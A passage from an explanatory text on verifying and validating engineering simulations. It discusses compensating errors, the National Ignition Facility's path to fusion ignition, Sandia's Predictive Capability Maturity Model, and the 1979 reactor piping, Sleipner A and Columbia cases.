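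The rule has a weakness if people apply it rigidly. The cloud model may have passed its tests and still be wrong about the clouds in large storms. If nobody may change it, the scientists will have to distort the front model to compensate. When a prediction for the front fails, they should therefore be allowed to revise the cloud model, but only on the basis of new cloud measurements. This keeps Pronskikh's main protection, because the data on fronts never set the coefficients for clouds.

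Some models are also hard to separate from the numerical method. Codes for shock waves often include artificial viscosity, a fictitious friction that Los Alamos scientists introduced in the 1940s to spread a shock over several cells so that the calculation would not break down. Its strength depends on the size of the cells, so refining the mesh changes the equations as well as the numerical error. Pronskikh responds that programmers can still check whether the code calculates such a term as written, even if the term is physically unrealistic. He is right, but this check finds only programming mistakes, and he concedes that verification and validation remain entangled in some cases.

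His second recommendation is to simulate the same system with two or more models. Accelerator physicists can compare MAD and Synergia, two codes that make different assumptions about how a beam behaves. But both rely on the same equations of electromagnetism, so they could still share an error.

### When two errors cancel

The Duhem problem also affects successful predictions, because two errors can cancel, as they nearly did in the basketball's 50-metre drop. Tuning makes such a pair of errors hard to remove. Suppose the true stress in a metal part is 100 megapascals and the code's coarse mesh adds 8. An analyst who does not know this tunes a coefficient in the material model until the result matches the experiment, so the coefficient now subtracts 8. When a colleague later halves the cell size, the mesh error drops to 2 and the predicted stress falls from 100 to 94.

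| Calculation | Mesh error | Effect of tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse mesh, original coefficient | +8 | 0 | 108 |
| Coarse mesh, tuned coefficient | +8 | −8 | 100 |
| Finer mesh, tuned coefficient | +2 | −8 | 94 |
| Finer mesh, original coefficient | +2 | 0 | 102 |

The colleague has cut the numerical error to a quarter of its size, but the result has gone from exactly right to 6 per cent too low. If the team judges every change by how well the result matches the experiment, it will reject the finer mesh and keep the coarser one, in which two errors of 8 per cent cancel each other.

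The tuned code can give wrong predictions when the team uses it on a different part. In a part with gentler curves, the same coarse mesh might add only 3 to the predicted stress, but the tuned coefficient still removes 8. The prediction is then 5 too low, and the designer believes the part is safer than it is.

A mesh study can expose the cancellation without a new experiment. For a second-order method, Richardson extrapolation from 100 and 94 gives a converged result of 94 − 6/3 = 92 with the tuned coefficient. The tuned equations are therefore wrong by 8, which the numerical error on the coarse mesh had hidden. A third mesh should give 92.5 if the extrapolation is right. The analyst can then restore the original coefficient and report 102 with a numerical error of about 2.

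Estimating the mesh error before tuning prevents the problem. Teams should also judge a numerical improvement with a numerical test. If the colleague's finer mesh passes a convergence study, the team should keep it and investigate the new disagreement with the experiment as a failed prediction.

In large codes, the two errors may be impossible to tell apart by inspection. Rider warns that numerical error can look like a model of small-scale physics, or even act as one, "competing with physics". For example, a coarse mesh smooths out small swirls in a fluid, much as a turbulence model does. Developers who tune the turbulence model on that mesh are tuning the combined effect of the model and the mesh.

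An old code can then become the standard for judging its replacement. Rider quotes a 1998 plan for the US weapons laboratories that called for detailed comparisons to ensure that the new codes could "faithfully reproduce the results of previous legacy codes" wherever the old ones were trusted. This is a sensible way to find mistakes in new software. But if the old code gave 100 because two errors cancelled, a better code that inherits its coefficients will give 94 and disagree with both the old code and the experiment. In a later talk, *The Scientific Method and Computational Science*, Rider describes a legacy code's solutions as the starting definition of "good". He has long experience at Los Alamos and Sandia, but he does not say how many improvements teams rejected for this reason.

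### The National Ignition Campaign

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory shows how long it can take to learn from a failed prediction. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a hohlraum, a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser, and fill it with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the ablator, the outer layer of a tiny capsule in the cylinder. The rest of the capsule implodes and squeezes the deuterium and tritium inside, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until their nuclei fuse. Fusion produces helium nuclei, or alpha particles, and if these heat the fuel enough, the reaction sustains itself. The laboratory counts a shot as ignition if the fusion energy exceeds the laser energy delivered to the target.

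The US nuclear weapons agency set up the National Ignition Campaign in 2005 to reach this goal, and experiments began in 2009. The researchers aimed to produce five to ten times the energy the laser supplied. Leading simulation codes predicted that the designs would ignite, or at least that alpha particles would heat the fuel substantially. Crandall (2012) reported to the Department of Energy in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* that neither had happened by mid-2012.

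The campaign measured its progress with an experimental ignition threshold factor, calculated from the number of neutrons a shot produced and how tightly it compressed the fuel. In *Status and Plans of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012), a factor of 1 means an even chance of releasing more than a megajoule. Crandall put the factor for significant alpha heating at 0.3 to 0.5, while the best experiments had reached 0.1. In a 2013 paper, Edwards and colleagues reported neutron yields about 3 to 10 times lower than simulated. The team had achieved 80 to 90 per cent of most design values, but in separate shots.

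By then researchers had already fitted the simulations to many of the measurements. For the experiments of June 2011, *A High-Resolution Integrated Model of the National Ignition Campaign Cryogenic Layered Experiments* adjusted the simulated laser power until the shock speeds, implosion speed and time of peak fusion matched the data. It also tuned the transfer of energy between laser beams to match the shape of the implosion, so none of these measurements could still show whether the model was right.

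One adjustment turned out to be partly a compensating error. To reproduce the capsule's motion, modellers had to alter the strength of the X-rays by up to 60 per cent, with the amount changing during the shot. Shortly before the May 2012 review, they tried an improved equation of state for the ablator, and the correction fell to about 20 per cent. Most of the original correction had apparently compensated for a poor description of the capsule's material. Crandall still considered the remaining 20 per cent a substantial anomaly that needed investigation.

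The reviewers ruled out the laser and its operation as the cause of the low yield, and praised the quality of the measurements. That left three main explanations, which the researchers had begun to test.

| Suspected cause | Evidence by mid-2012 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Ablator material mixing into the fuel | Yield fell sharply once more than about 300 nanograms had mixed in | Thicker and smoother capsules |
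| Implosion too slow | X-rays drove the capsule less efficiently than predicted | More laser power, and direct measurement of the X-rays reaching the capsule |
| Uneven compression | Neutron detectors in different positions suggested denser fuel at the poles | More detectors and a thinner filling tube |

To trace the cause of the mixing, the researchers placed small amounts of germanium and copper at known depths in the ablator. When either element reached the hot fuel, it gave off distinctive X-rays, which showed where the contamination came from. The results pointed to ripples growing on the capsule's outer surface. The designers had assumed that mixing would not become a problem until the laser had worn the ablator down to 0.28 milligrams, but it became one at 0.40 milligrams.

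Mixing and speed were hard to treat separately. The yield collapsed when the implosion exceeded about 300 kilometres a second, which was below the goal of 370. Driving the capsule harder therefore made the mixing worse, while a thicker capsule needed more laser energy to reach the same speed.

The team proposed to continue with thicker capsules and a more powerful laser until the end of 2012. The reviewers supported this but judged ignition that year "highly unlikely". They also warned that the codes matched experiments too poorly to be of much use in choosing the next ones. If the new shots did not show alpha heating and substantial progress, they wanted the programme to shift towards understanding the physics and improving the models. The campaign ended in September without ignition.

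The failures had refuted the combination of those capsules, that laser pulse and the codes used to design them, but another combination could still succeed. Some observers went further than this evidence allowed. Rider's later talk includes a slide by Tim Trucano, one of the founders of V&V at Sandia, with the remark that ignition at NIF "isn't going to happen".

### From the failed shots to ignition

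After the campaign, Livermore's researchers went back to a shot from 21 March 2012, which had compressed its fuel more than any previous shot. Clark and colleagues simulated a perfect capsule in perfectly even X-rays, then added the known defects one at a time. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023) reproduce these results in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*.

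| Simulation | Neutrons | Multiple of measured yield |
|---|---|---|
| No defects | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 79 |
| Rough capsule surface only (2D) | about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | 16 |
| Uneven X-rays only (2D) | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 9 |
| Membrane holding the capsule only (2D) | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 |
| All defects (2D) | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 |
| All defects (3D) | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 |
| Measured | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |

The membrane, which researchers call the tent, did the most damage on its own. As the capsule imploded, the disturbance from the membrane pushed fingers of cold fuel into the hot centre. Individually, the three defects cut the yield by factors of 5, 8 and 15. If their effects were independent, together they would cut it by a factor of 600, but the two-dimensional simulation that combines them gives a factor of only 30. The defects partly spoil the same fuel, so nobody can assign each one a fixed share of the shortfall.

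Adding the third dimension nearly halved the simulated yield again. In an earlier version of this analysis, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2015) reported simulated yields of 125 times the measured yield in one dimension and 1.5 times in three. The best two-dimensional simulations published before that had predicted 15 times the measured yield.

This is a good explanation of the miss, but the modellers knew the measured yield when they ran the simulations, and the list of defects came partly from studying the failed shots. A harder test was a shot of a different design, fired in September 2013 with a new laser pulse. In the simulations of that shot, the membrane reduced the yield by a factor of 5 and the uneven X-rays reduced it by a factor of 20. The main problem had changed, so fixing only the membrane would have helped much less in the new design.

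Kustowski and colleagues trace the later progress mainly to changes in the experiments. The new pulse made the implosion more stable, and alpha heating appeared in 2013. The researchers then replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones, put less gas in the hohlraum and shortened the pulse. Rosen (2014) reported that after two shots with fusion fuel, diamond capsules had already yielded more than three times as much energy as the plastic capsules of 2012. Larger capsules followed, and in August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser light. Attempts to repeat it showed that the design was extremely sensitive to small differences between targets and between laser pulses.

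For the next campaign, the laboratory raised the laser energy to 2.05 megajoules. Simulations with HYDRA, Livermore's main code for this work, indicated that a thicker ablator would make good use of the extra energy and reduce contamination of the fuel. On 5 December 2022, a shot with this design released 3.15 megajoules, about one and a half times the energy the laser delivered. The codes had helped the researchers choose this design, but the researchers had also moved towards designs that tolerated the defects the codes had once left out.

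### The forecast for the December 2022 shot

A few days before the shot, Livermore's modelling team gave the laboratory's leaders a probability of ignition. The team had used the earlier misses to estimate how far the next shot might fall short, because HYDRA was still not accurate enough to predict the yield directly.

For each repeat of the August 2021 shot, the team worked out which combinations of defects, such as uneven X-rays and mixing, would make the simulation match the measurements. This required about a million calculations, far too many for HYDRA, so they trained a neural network to imitate it, using about 30,000 HYDRA runs. They combined the results from the repeats into a distribution of defects. The team then adapted the network to the new design with a few dozen more simulations, applied the same distribution, and counted how often the result was ignition.

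This response to a miss widens the uncertainty without repairing the code. It assumes that the new design will have roughly the same defects as the old one. The fitted defects may also compensate for physics that HYDRA gets wrong, just as the tuned coefficient compensated for a coarse mesh. The forecast would then be wrong if that physics mattered more, or less, in the new design.

The published probabilities differ. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives a forecast of 50.2 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent for the August 2021 design. Kustowski and colleagues give 48 and 7 per cent. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* reports that the laboratory's director spoke of a "better than 50% chance" at the press conference announcing the result.

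*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, August 2025) gives a higher number, reporting that before the experiment the team's model predicted ignition with a probability greater than 70 per cent. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives 74 per cent. It also reports, from an interview with co-author Kelli Humbird, that later changes to the model's physics improved its predictions from 50 to 70 per cent. If these are the original forecast and the published figure, the published figure comes from a model that the team revised after giving its forecast to the laboratory's leaders. The revision may well be an improvement, but the prediction to judge is the one from before the shot, about 50 per cent.

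A single success is weak evidence that a forecast of 50 per cent was accurate, since a failure would have fitted it equally well. It is better evidence against the view that the new design was no better than the old one. Ignition was about three times as likely under the forecast as under that view on the laboratory's figures, and about seven times as likely on Kustowski's. The team had also predicted a range of yields, and the measured yield fell near the upper end of the middle half of that range.

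Humbird said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model" and hoped to repeat the exercise. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots at 2.05 megajoules agreed with the predictions, which is stronger evidence than the first success. They also suggest using the method to help decide on future upgrades to the laser. For that, the team would have to assume that the defects seen at today's energies stay the same at higher ones, because there are no shots at those energies to test the assumption.

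## Summarising the evidence for the person who decides

The official who certifies a weapon or approves a reactor seldom has time to read the mesh studies and test reports behind a prediction, so someone has to summarise them. Kelly, Rider and colleagues argue in *I Don't Wanna Grow Up...Stuck at Predictive Capability Maturity Model Level Zero* that without V&V, decision makers can only have faith in the modeller or the software. Eckert, Mullins and colleagues (2019) open a Sandia training course, *Introduction to using the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, with the reasons people give for such faith: the analyst has been doing this for 50 years, the computer was the biggest available, or the work is due today and so had better be credible.

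Sandia summarises the evidence with the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM), a table that rates how thoroughly a team has built and checked a simulation for a stated use. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano introduced it in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2007), partly in reaction to repeated claims that a simulation with more detailed physics must predict better and that the results of a sufficiently trusted scientist need no further support.

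### Six elements and four levels

A team rates six elements of its work from 0 to 3. At level 0 it relies on the analyst's judgement. At level 1 it has made some informal checks, and at level 2 some formal ones. Level 3 requires formal checks of essentially everything, with independent reviewers. The table lists what a team must have done to reach each level above 0.

| Element | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
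|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Modelled the major parts, with large simplifications | Modelled the major parts and some minor ones accurately | Modelled the object as built, including gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Used some physics-based models, fitted to data from related systems | Used physics-based models for all important processes, with much calibration | Used physics-based models throughout, with little calibration |
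| Code verification | Tested the software regularly and compared it with a few known solutions | Measured the order of accuracy of some algorithms | Measured the order of accuracy of all important algorithms |
| Solution verification | Judged the effect of numerical error qualitatively | Shown that the error is small for some quantities, and had someone else check the inputs | Shown that it is small for all important quantities, and had someone else repeat the important runs |
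| Model validation | Compared predictions with experiments of limited relevance or unknown accuracy | Measured the accuracy of some key predictions | Measured the accuracy of all important predictions under conditions close to the intended use |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Calculated the effect of uncertain inputs, without separating chance from ignorance | Separated the two, and calculated the effect of most parameters | Treated all uncertainties thoroughly, including those in the model itself |

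Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Level 2 also requires some peer review of every element, though an informal or internal review is enough.

The physics element also covers how a team calibrated its model. Suppose two models match the same experiment equally well, but one team tuned its model on tests of single effects and the other on tests of the whole system. Oberkampf and colleagues credit the first model with more predictive capability, because the second model's coefficients may be compensating for errors elsewhere, as the tuned coefficient compensated for the coarse mesh.

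Another rule caps the ratings for validation and uncertainty at two levels above the lower of the two verification ratings, because numerical error can spoil a comparison with experiment. The rule is lenient, because a team with no idea of its mesh error can still score 2 for validation.

### A completed table

In the heated wall example from the previous section, the code's last prediction was 20 degrees too low because a gap had opened between the wall's two layers. The designers now want to run the heater at a higher power. The code predicts 190°C at that power, and the limit is 220°C. A colleague has reviewed the work on the code, the mesh and the validation.

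| Element | What the team has done | Achieved | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Modelled both layers, but not the gap | 1 | 2 |
| Physics | Modelled conduction, but not how warping affects it | 1 | 2 |
| Code verification | Tested the software regularly, and measured an order of 1.99 against 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Solution verification | Estimated the error from three meshes, but only the analyst checked the inputs | 1.5 | 2 |
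| Validation | Compared peak temperatures at two heater powers, with measurement uncertainties | 2 | 3 |
| Uncertainty | Calculated the effect of the heater's power, but of little else | 1 | 2 |

The 1.5 is a partial score, which Oberkampf and colleagues allow when a team has met only some of a level's requirements. They colour a cell green if the element meets its target, yellow if it falls short by up to one level, pink for up to two and red for up to three. Here code verification is green and every other element is yellow.

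The validation target is 3 because the wall will run hotter than in any test so far. To reach a 3, the team has to test a wall at about the power the designers want. The geometry and physics ratings point to the missing gap.

Oberkampf and colleagues want the people who know an element best to rate it as it is now, not in a state that is "nearly" attained or would look good in a programme review. They also want the team to rate its work without regard to the targets. The customer should still set the targets at the start, for the same reason that any other pass criterion should be set then.

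### What the ratings leave out

The wall's validation rating is 2 even though the last prediction was wrong by 20 degrees. The rating reflects how carefully the team compared the code with experiment, not how well the two agreed. Oberkampf and colleagues found that users often mistook a rising rating for a sign that the predictions had become more accurate.

One example is a component with welded joints. The analysts had ignored variations in the strength of the welds, so they scored 0 for their treatment of uncertainty. They then ran several simulations, found that the variations had a large effect, and raised their score to 1. The predictions were no more accurate than before, but the decision maker now knew about an uncertainty that the analysts had previously ignored.

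Solution verification is a partial exception, since its upper levels require the numerical error to be small.

The ratings also don't show whether the system is good enough, since an accurate model may predict that a wall will overheat. Oberkampf and colleagues deliberately kept accuracy requirements out of the PCMM because these requirements keep changing and depend on the budget, the consequences of failure and the decision maker's attitude to risk.

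They followed NASA in this, which developed a standard for models and simulations after the loss of *Columbia*. The 2006 interim version separated the credibility of a simulation from the credibility a project needed, which Oberkampf and colleagues called a major step forward. The permanent standard, NASA-STD-7009, is now in revision B and uses scales from 0 to 4, whereas the top score in the PCMM is 3.

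The 2008 edition of NASA's standard also rated the qualifications of the people involved. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model*, considered a similar element for Sandia but judged it "too hot to handle" in the near term. That leaves a gap, because results can depend heavily on who runs the code.

### Margins and uncertainties

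The weapons laboratories use quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) to judge whether a system meets its requirement. Oberkampf and colleagues note that people use the term differently. They take it to mean comparing predicted performance with required performance, allowing for uncertainty in both.

Suppose a bracket has to carry at least 100 kilonewtons, and the code predicts that it will break at 130, with an uncertainty of 20. The margin is 30, and a common summary divides it by the uncertainty:

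(130 − 100) / 20 = 1.5

A ratio above 1 means the low end of the prediction, here 110, is above the threshold. The C + U ≤ L test becomes C − U ≥ L because the requirement is now a minimum.

The ratio depends heavily on which uncertainties the analyst includes. Suppose numerical error and uncertain inputs together contribute 10, and model error contributes 17.3. If these two contributions are independent, they combine to √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20. An analyst who leaves out model error halves the uncertainty and doubles the ratio.

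| What the analyst includes | Uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error and inputs | 10 | 3.0 |
| Model error as well | 20 | 1.5 |
| An uncertainty of 15 in the required load as well | 25 | 1.2 |
| The same, doubled for about 95 per cent confidence | 50 | 0.6 |

All four rows describe the same bracket. The last row assumes that the earlier figures are standard uncertainties. A decision maker who sees only "3.0" might approve a bracket that fails the test in the last row.

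A team has to examine the uncertainty in the model itself to reach level 3 for uncertainty in the PCMM table, so a decision maker who sees a ratio of 3 next to level 1 for uncertainty should ask about model error. If the team then does the missing work, its level will rise, but its ratio may fall to 1.5. A manager who rewards high ratios will discourage that work.

### Averages and easy points

Critics object that maturity scores describe process, and that organisations will average the scores and treat them as targets. The PCMM paper accepts the first point and warns against averaging, which it compares to calculating the strength of a chain by averaging the strength of its links.

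Suppose one project scores 2 on every element, while another scores 3, 3, 3, 0, 2 and 1 in the order of the tables above. Both average 2, but the second team has no idea how large its numerical error is. Averaging also counts the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, although the levels only give an order. The scale allows scores such as 1.5, which makes averaging more tempting.

They expected managers to demand a single figure anyway, so they proposed reporting the lowest, average and highest scores together. In their example, four subsystems with six scores each give 0, 1.1 and 2. The reader can at least see from the zero that there is a problem, but not that three of the 24 scores are zero, in two different subsystems. Hills and colleagues reject summary indexes altogether because such indexes lose too much information and their apparent precision is likely to deceive.

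The wall example shows how a manager could end up chasing scores. A colleague could check the input files in an afternoon, which would raise solution verification from 1.5 to 2 and turn a yellow cell green. Testing a hotter wall might take months and would also turn only one cell green, but only the test could show whether the 190°C prediction is realistic. A manager who counts green cells would have the input files checked and might postpone the test.

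Hills and colleagues report no case of a team manipulating its scores in this way, but they found an unwritten rule that simulations for the nuclear weapons programme should reach level 2. They considered the rule wrong because analyses with lower ratings often give decision makers useful information. A rule like that gives teams a reason to chase scores.

### What Sandia's users found wrong

By 2013 Sandia had revised the PCMM twice, dividing its elements into more detailed parts and placing more weight on the quality of the evidence. Hills and colleagues reviewed it again and sought out some of its most vocal sceptics.

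| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Even V&V specialists interpreted some descriptions differently | Rewrote the descriptions and listed the extra evidence each level needs |
| Some analysts filled in the table quickly and alone, while other teams held a series of meetings | Specified a team with a customer, an analyst, a developer, an experimentalist and a PCMM specialist |
| Users took "maturity" to be a grade | Changed "maturity level" to "level" and removed the headings that linked levels to consequences |
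| Teams thought they needed the same level everywhere | Made clear that targets can differ between elements |
| Assessments had little effect outside the team | Added an element for the customer's requirements and a record of the assessment's impact |

In the original report's summary, level 2 requires some review by an external group, but in the main text an internal group is enough. Two teams that had done the same work could therefore give themselves different ratings.

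Before starting the revised process, a team must also know what the customer needs, have a PIRT, and have some evidence that the code can handle problems of this kind. Team members first separately rate the elements they know about, then meet to agree on scores. If they can't agree, they record the range of scores, which gives the decision maker more information than a forced compromise would.

Four Sandia projects tried an intermediate version of the PCMM. The team studying the B61 bomb as an aircraft carries it found a gap in its validation hierarchy, and said the exercise had made it think about important uncertainties. That gap is the best evidence for the PCMM, because it was a specific weakness that the team could then fix. Participants across the projects also reported better communication within their teams and with customers.

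The trials exposed problems that new wording could not solve. Some participants found the table too complicated and too subjective, and asked how each part related to credibility. Some projects had no PIRT, and some people did not know what one was. Customers were sometimes unwilling to set target levels and left the simulation specialists to set the standard for their own work.

Attitudes to the PCMM had varied before the revision too. Some users had learned a lot, while another view was "this was a waste of my time, my customer trusts me". Hills and colleagues left open whether the PCMM helps analysts do better work and how to weigh its benefits against its costs. They recommended leaving the new version unchanged for several years so that Sandia could find out.

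The new version had nine elements, but the 2019 training course used six again. Eckert and colleagues tell participants that the PCMM is not "an absolute number or a score". They run it as a guided discussion, for example with an hour for each element. The team answers questions about its evidence and decides what to do about the gaps. This removes much of the temptation to average scores or aim for high ones.

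They also say that the PCMM is not a mechanism for "poking holes in analysis credibility". That may encourage people to be open about weaknesses, but a decision maker needs somebody to look for them. In a discussion of the wall, for instance, somebody should ask what would happen if the two layers separated.

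## Three engineering cases: reactor piping, Sleipner A and Columbia

Someone with authority still has to act on the evidence after it is summarised. In 1979 the NRC shut five American reactors after finding a faulty formula in a piping code. In 1991 the Sleipner A platform sank in a Norwegian fjord because its designers trusted a wrong stress calculation. In 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up after engineers had discounted an alarming prediction about damage to its heat shield. The cases differ in what people had checked, what the check showed, who had the power to act, and what changed.

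### Reactor piping, 1979

The pipes that carry emergency cooling water to a reactor have to survive an earthquake, so designers calculate the stresses that shaking would cause. The engineering firm Stone & Webster calculated them with the program PIPESTRESS.

An earthquake shakes a pipe sideways and up and down at once. Because the pipe runs around corners, both motions can load the same point in the same direction. PIPESTRESS calculated the largest load from each motion separately, without recording when it occurred. A subroutine called SHOCK 2 then added these loads with their signs, so a positive load offset a negative one. For loads of +10 and −8 kilonewtons, this method gives 2 kilonewtons, while adding the magnitudes gives 18.

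| Way of combining the loads | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding them with their signs (SHOCK 2) | 2 kN |
| Root of the sum of the squares | 12.8 kN |
| Adding their sizes | 18 kN |

The pipe swings both ways and the two loads may peak at different times, so engineers cannot assume that one will cancel the other. NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) explains that adding loads with their signs is legitimate only in a far more complex calculation that tracks them over time.

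The piping had passed several checks. In 1974 Stone & Webster reviewed pipes as installed at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, and PIPESTRESS gave acceptable stresses. The regulator had also seen the method, because the plant's operating licence application specified the code. But NRC staff only audited such programs. Since 1974 they had been preparing standard piping problems to test the programs, and the first five solutions appeared in December 1977, years after the plants were designed. Code verification in the strict sense would probably have missed the mistake anyway, because SHOCK 2 added the numbers as its programmers intended and the mistake was in the formula.

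The mistake came to light because the manufacturer's drawings gave the wrong weight for some check valves. In 1978 Stone & Webster was modifying Beaver Valley's emergency cooling system and entered the pipes into a newer program, NUPIPE. The reanalysis with the correct weight showed stresses above the permitted level. The plant's operator, Duquesne Light, reported this to the NRC in October and blamed a hand calculation, then in November called that report erroneous. In December it wrote that one pipe had needed modification and that the work was finished. It also mentioned that the two programs summed forces differently, but said the older method was acceptable for a plant of that generation.

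An NRC inspector kept asking questions. The chronology that the NRC (1979) sent to Congress lists follow-up calls on five days in November and December, a site visit, and a request by memorandum in January that the NRC reconcile the two programs' results. Stone & Webster had a policy of not handing over its computer runs, so the parties met on 8 March 1979. The NRC staff arrived believing that both programs were sound and that an input error explained the discrepancy. At the meeting they learned how SHOCK 2 added the loads.

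The NRC took five days to act on the error, which had taken five months to find. On 13 March Denton (1979), who directed its office of reactor regulation, ordered the owner of the two Surry reactors in Virginia to have them in cold shutdown within 48 hours. Similar orders went to Beaver Valley, FitzPatrick and Maine Yankee. Surry 2 was already shut for repairs, and Duquesne Light had suspended operation at Beaver Valley four days earlier. The owners had to reanalyse the pipes with a sound program and make any necessary changes, or show why they shouldn't have to.

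Witnesses for Stone & Webster told Congress that milder measures would have been safe. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, considered three and found that running the reactors at lower power would not reduce the pressure or temperature in the pipes, that nobody could forecast an earthquake well enough to keep watch for one, and that extra staff would not strengthen the pipes.

Estimates in Kenneke's *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions* (1979) put the extra cost of replacement power during the shutdown at about $1.4 million a day in total, excluding Surry 2. Kenneke reports that neither the NRC staff nor the owners compared this cost with the risk of letting the plants run, partly because the consequences of a severe earthquake were so hard to predict. NRC seismologists expected the smaller of the two design earthquakes to strike a given site in the eastern United States once every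 200 to 400 years, so the chance of one during a six-month reprieve was between 1 in 800 and 1 in 400 at each site. Whether avoiding that risk justified the cost depends on how many pipes would have broken, which nobody knew in March.

The reanalysis at Surry gives some idea.

| | Surry 1 | Surry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Piping problems reanalysed | 63 | 62 |
| Needed changes to the hardware | 19 | 17 |
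| Needed them because of excessive earthquake stress | 4 | 7 |

About 9 per cent of the piping problems needed new or altered supports because of earthquake loads. This figure makes the original analysis look better than it was, because when the first recalculation gave too high a stress, the owner could repeat it with a less pessimistic treatment of how the building and soil move together. The NRC approved this in May, after the shutdown, but required the owner to increase the forces by 50 per cent to compensate. Most of the other hardware changes were unrelated to the summation error. Some were needed because the pipes in the plant did not match the drawings, and in July the NRC extended that question to other plants in *Bulletin 79-14* (1979).

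The NRC had already looked for the summation error elsewhere. Its *Bulletin 79-07* (1979) required every owner to state how its programs combined loads and how those programs had been checked. At the NRC's *Briefing on Seismic Design Capability of Operating Reactors* (1979), staff reported that 25 operating plants had used the faulty method, in five programs from different firms. One program had evolved from another, but as far as the staff knew, the other three had independent origins. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky found it odd that so many experts had made the same mistake. A staff engineer replied that this kind of analysis had been new and that the NRC had taken no position on it before 1972.

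This weakens one of the checks the bulletin accepted, comparison with another piping program, because both programs could contain the same error. Asking directly about the formula was the better test.

The NRC shut only some of the plants whose calculations had used the method. Those for Indian Point 3 and the two Brunswick reactors had used it extensively, but the staff let these reactors run during the reanalysis because other parts of the calculations were conservative. Parameter, Inc.'s *Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-07* later found that the matter could be closed at 111 of 124 plants and proposed further action at the other 13.

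### Sleipner A, 1991

Sleipner A was a North Sea gas platform for Statoil, Norway's state oil company, designed to stand on a hollow concrete base of 24 cells. Four of the cells rose as shafts to carry the deck. Before fitting the deck, the builder, Norwegian Contractors, had to flood the base until it floated low in the water. On 23 August 1991 the crew was rehearsing this in a fjord near Stavanger when they heard a loud bang. The base began to leak and sank within minutes. Nobody was hurt. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that advised Statoil's inquiry, traced the leak to a crack in a cell wall.

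The wall bordered a tricell, the small triangular space between three neighbouring round cells. Tricells were open to the sea, so as the base sank lower, the water inside them pressed harder on the walls, which had much less pressure on their other side. The designers had checked these walls with a finite element model of the base, but its mesh was too coarse there, so it underestimated the shear stress by 47 per cent. The real stress was almost 1.9 times the calculated one. NAFEMS (2016), an association for engineering simulation, puts the underestimate at "some 45%".

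A mesh-error estimate or a hand calculation might have exposed the problem. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016) points out that the shear force in the tricell wall is statically determinate, meaning it can be calculated from the balance of forces alone. Water 65 metres deep exerts a pressure of about 650 kilonewtons per square metre. If a wall spans 4 metres, a round figure chosen for illustration, each metre of its height carries 2,600 kilonewtons. The two ends share this equally, so the shear force at each is 1,300 kilonewtons. A model that gave about 690 kilonewtons would be plainly wrong.

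The analysis error led to the loss of the platform because the reinforcement was also flawed. Steel bars with T-shaped heads crossed the joint between the walls, but they were only about a metre long and did not reach far enough into the concrete to anchor properly. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) adds that the stirrups, steel loops that help concrete resist shear, stopped just below the place where the wall broke. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) attributes the loss to two simultaneous errors, one in the analysis and one in the detailing of the steel.

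After the accident, a more careful finite element analysis predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres. This was close to the actual depth of 65 metres, but the analysts already knew that figure. Norwegian Contractors produced better evidence by testing eight full-scale sections of the structure. *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (Norwegian Petroleum Museum, 2018) reports that these tests confirmed the causes the company's engineers had identified.

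Norwegian Contractors and Statoil could both have stopped the operation, but neither had a reason to, because the wall was strong enough according to the calculation. The ballast test was the first check that could have shown the calculation was wrong, and it destroyed the structure. SINTEF put the total economic loss at about $700 million.

The company built a replacement. Collins and colleagues report that the company's engineers designed it with hand methods from the slide-rule era because a new computer analysis would have taken too long. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* recommends closer coordination between preliminary design and the computer model of the whole structure, and more emphasis on basic structural mechanics in teaching. Either change could help an engineer notice when a computed force is half what it should be.

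### Columbia, 2003

About 82 seconds after *Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. Cameras on the ground recorded the strike but not the damage. NASA and its contractors formed a team to estimate how serious the damage was. This account follows the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August.

The team used Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates a tile, to estimate damage to the tiles under the wing. Its developers had fitted it to tests with projectiles no larger than 3 cubic inches, and NASA normally used it for small debris, such as ice from the fuel tank. The team first estimated the foam's volume at 1,200 cubic inches (about 20 litres), 400 times that of the largest test projectile. The Boeing engineer who ran the calculation had used Crater only twice before and had reservations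 about using it here.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile's thickness. If that was right, hot gas could reach the wing's aluminium structure during re-entry. The team gave two reasons for discounting the result. Crater had usually overestimated the depth of damage in the tests with small projectiles, and it did not account for the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

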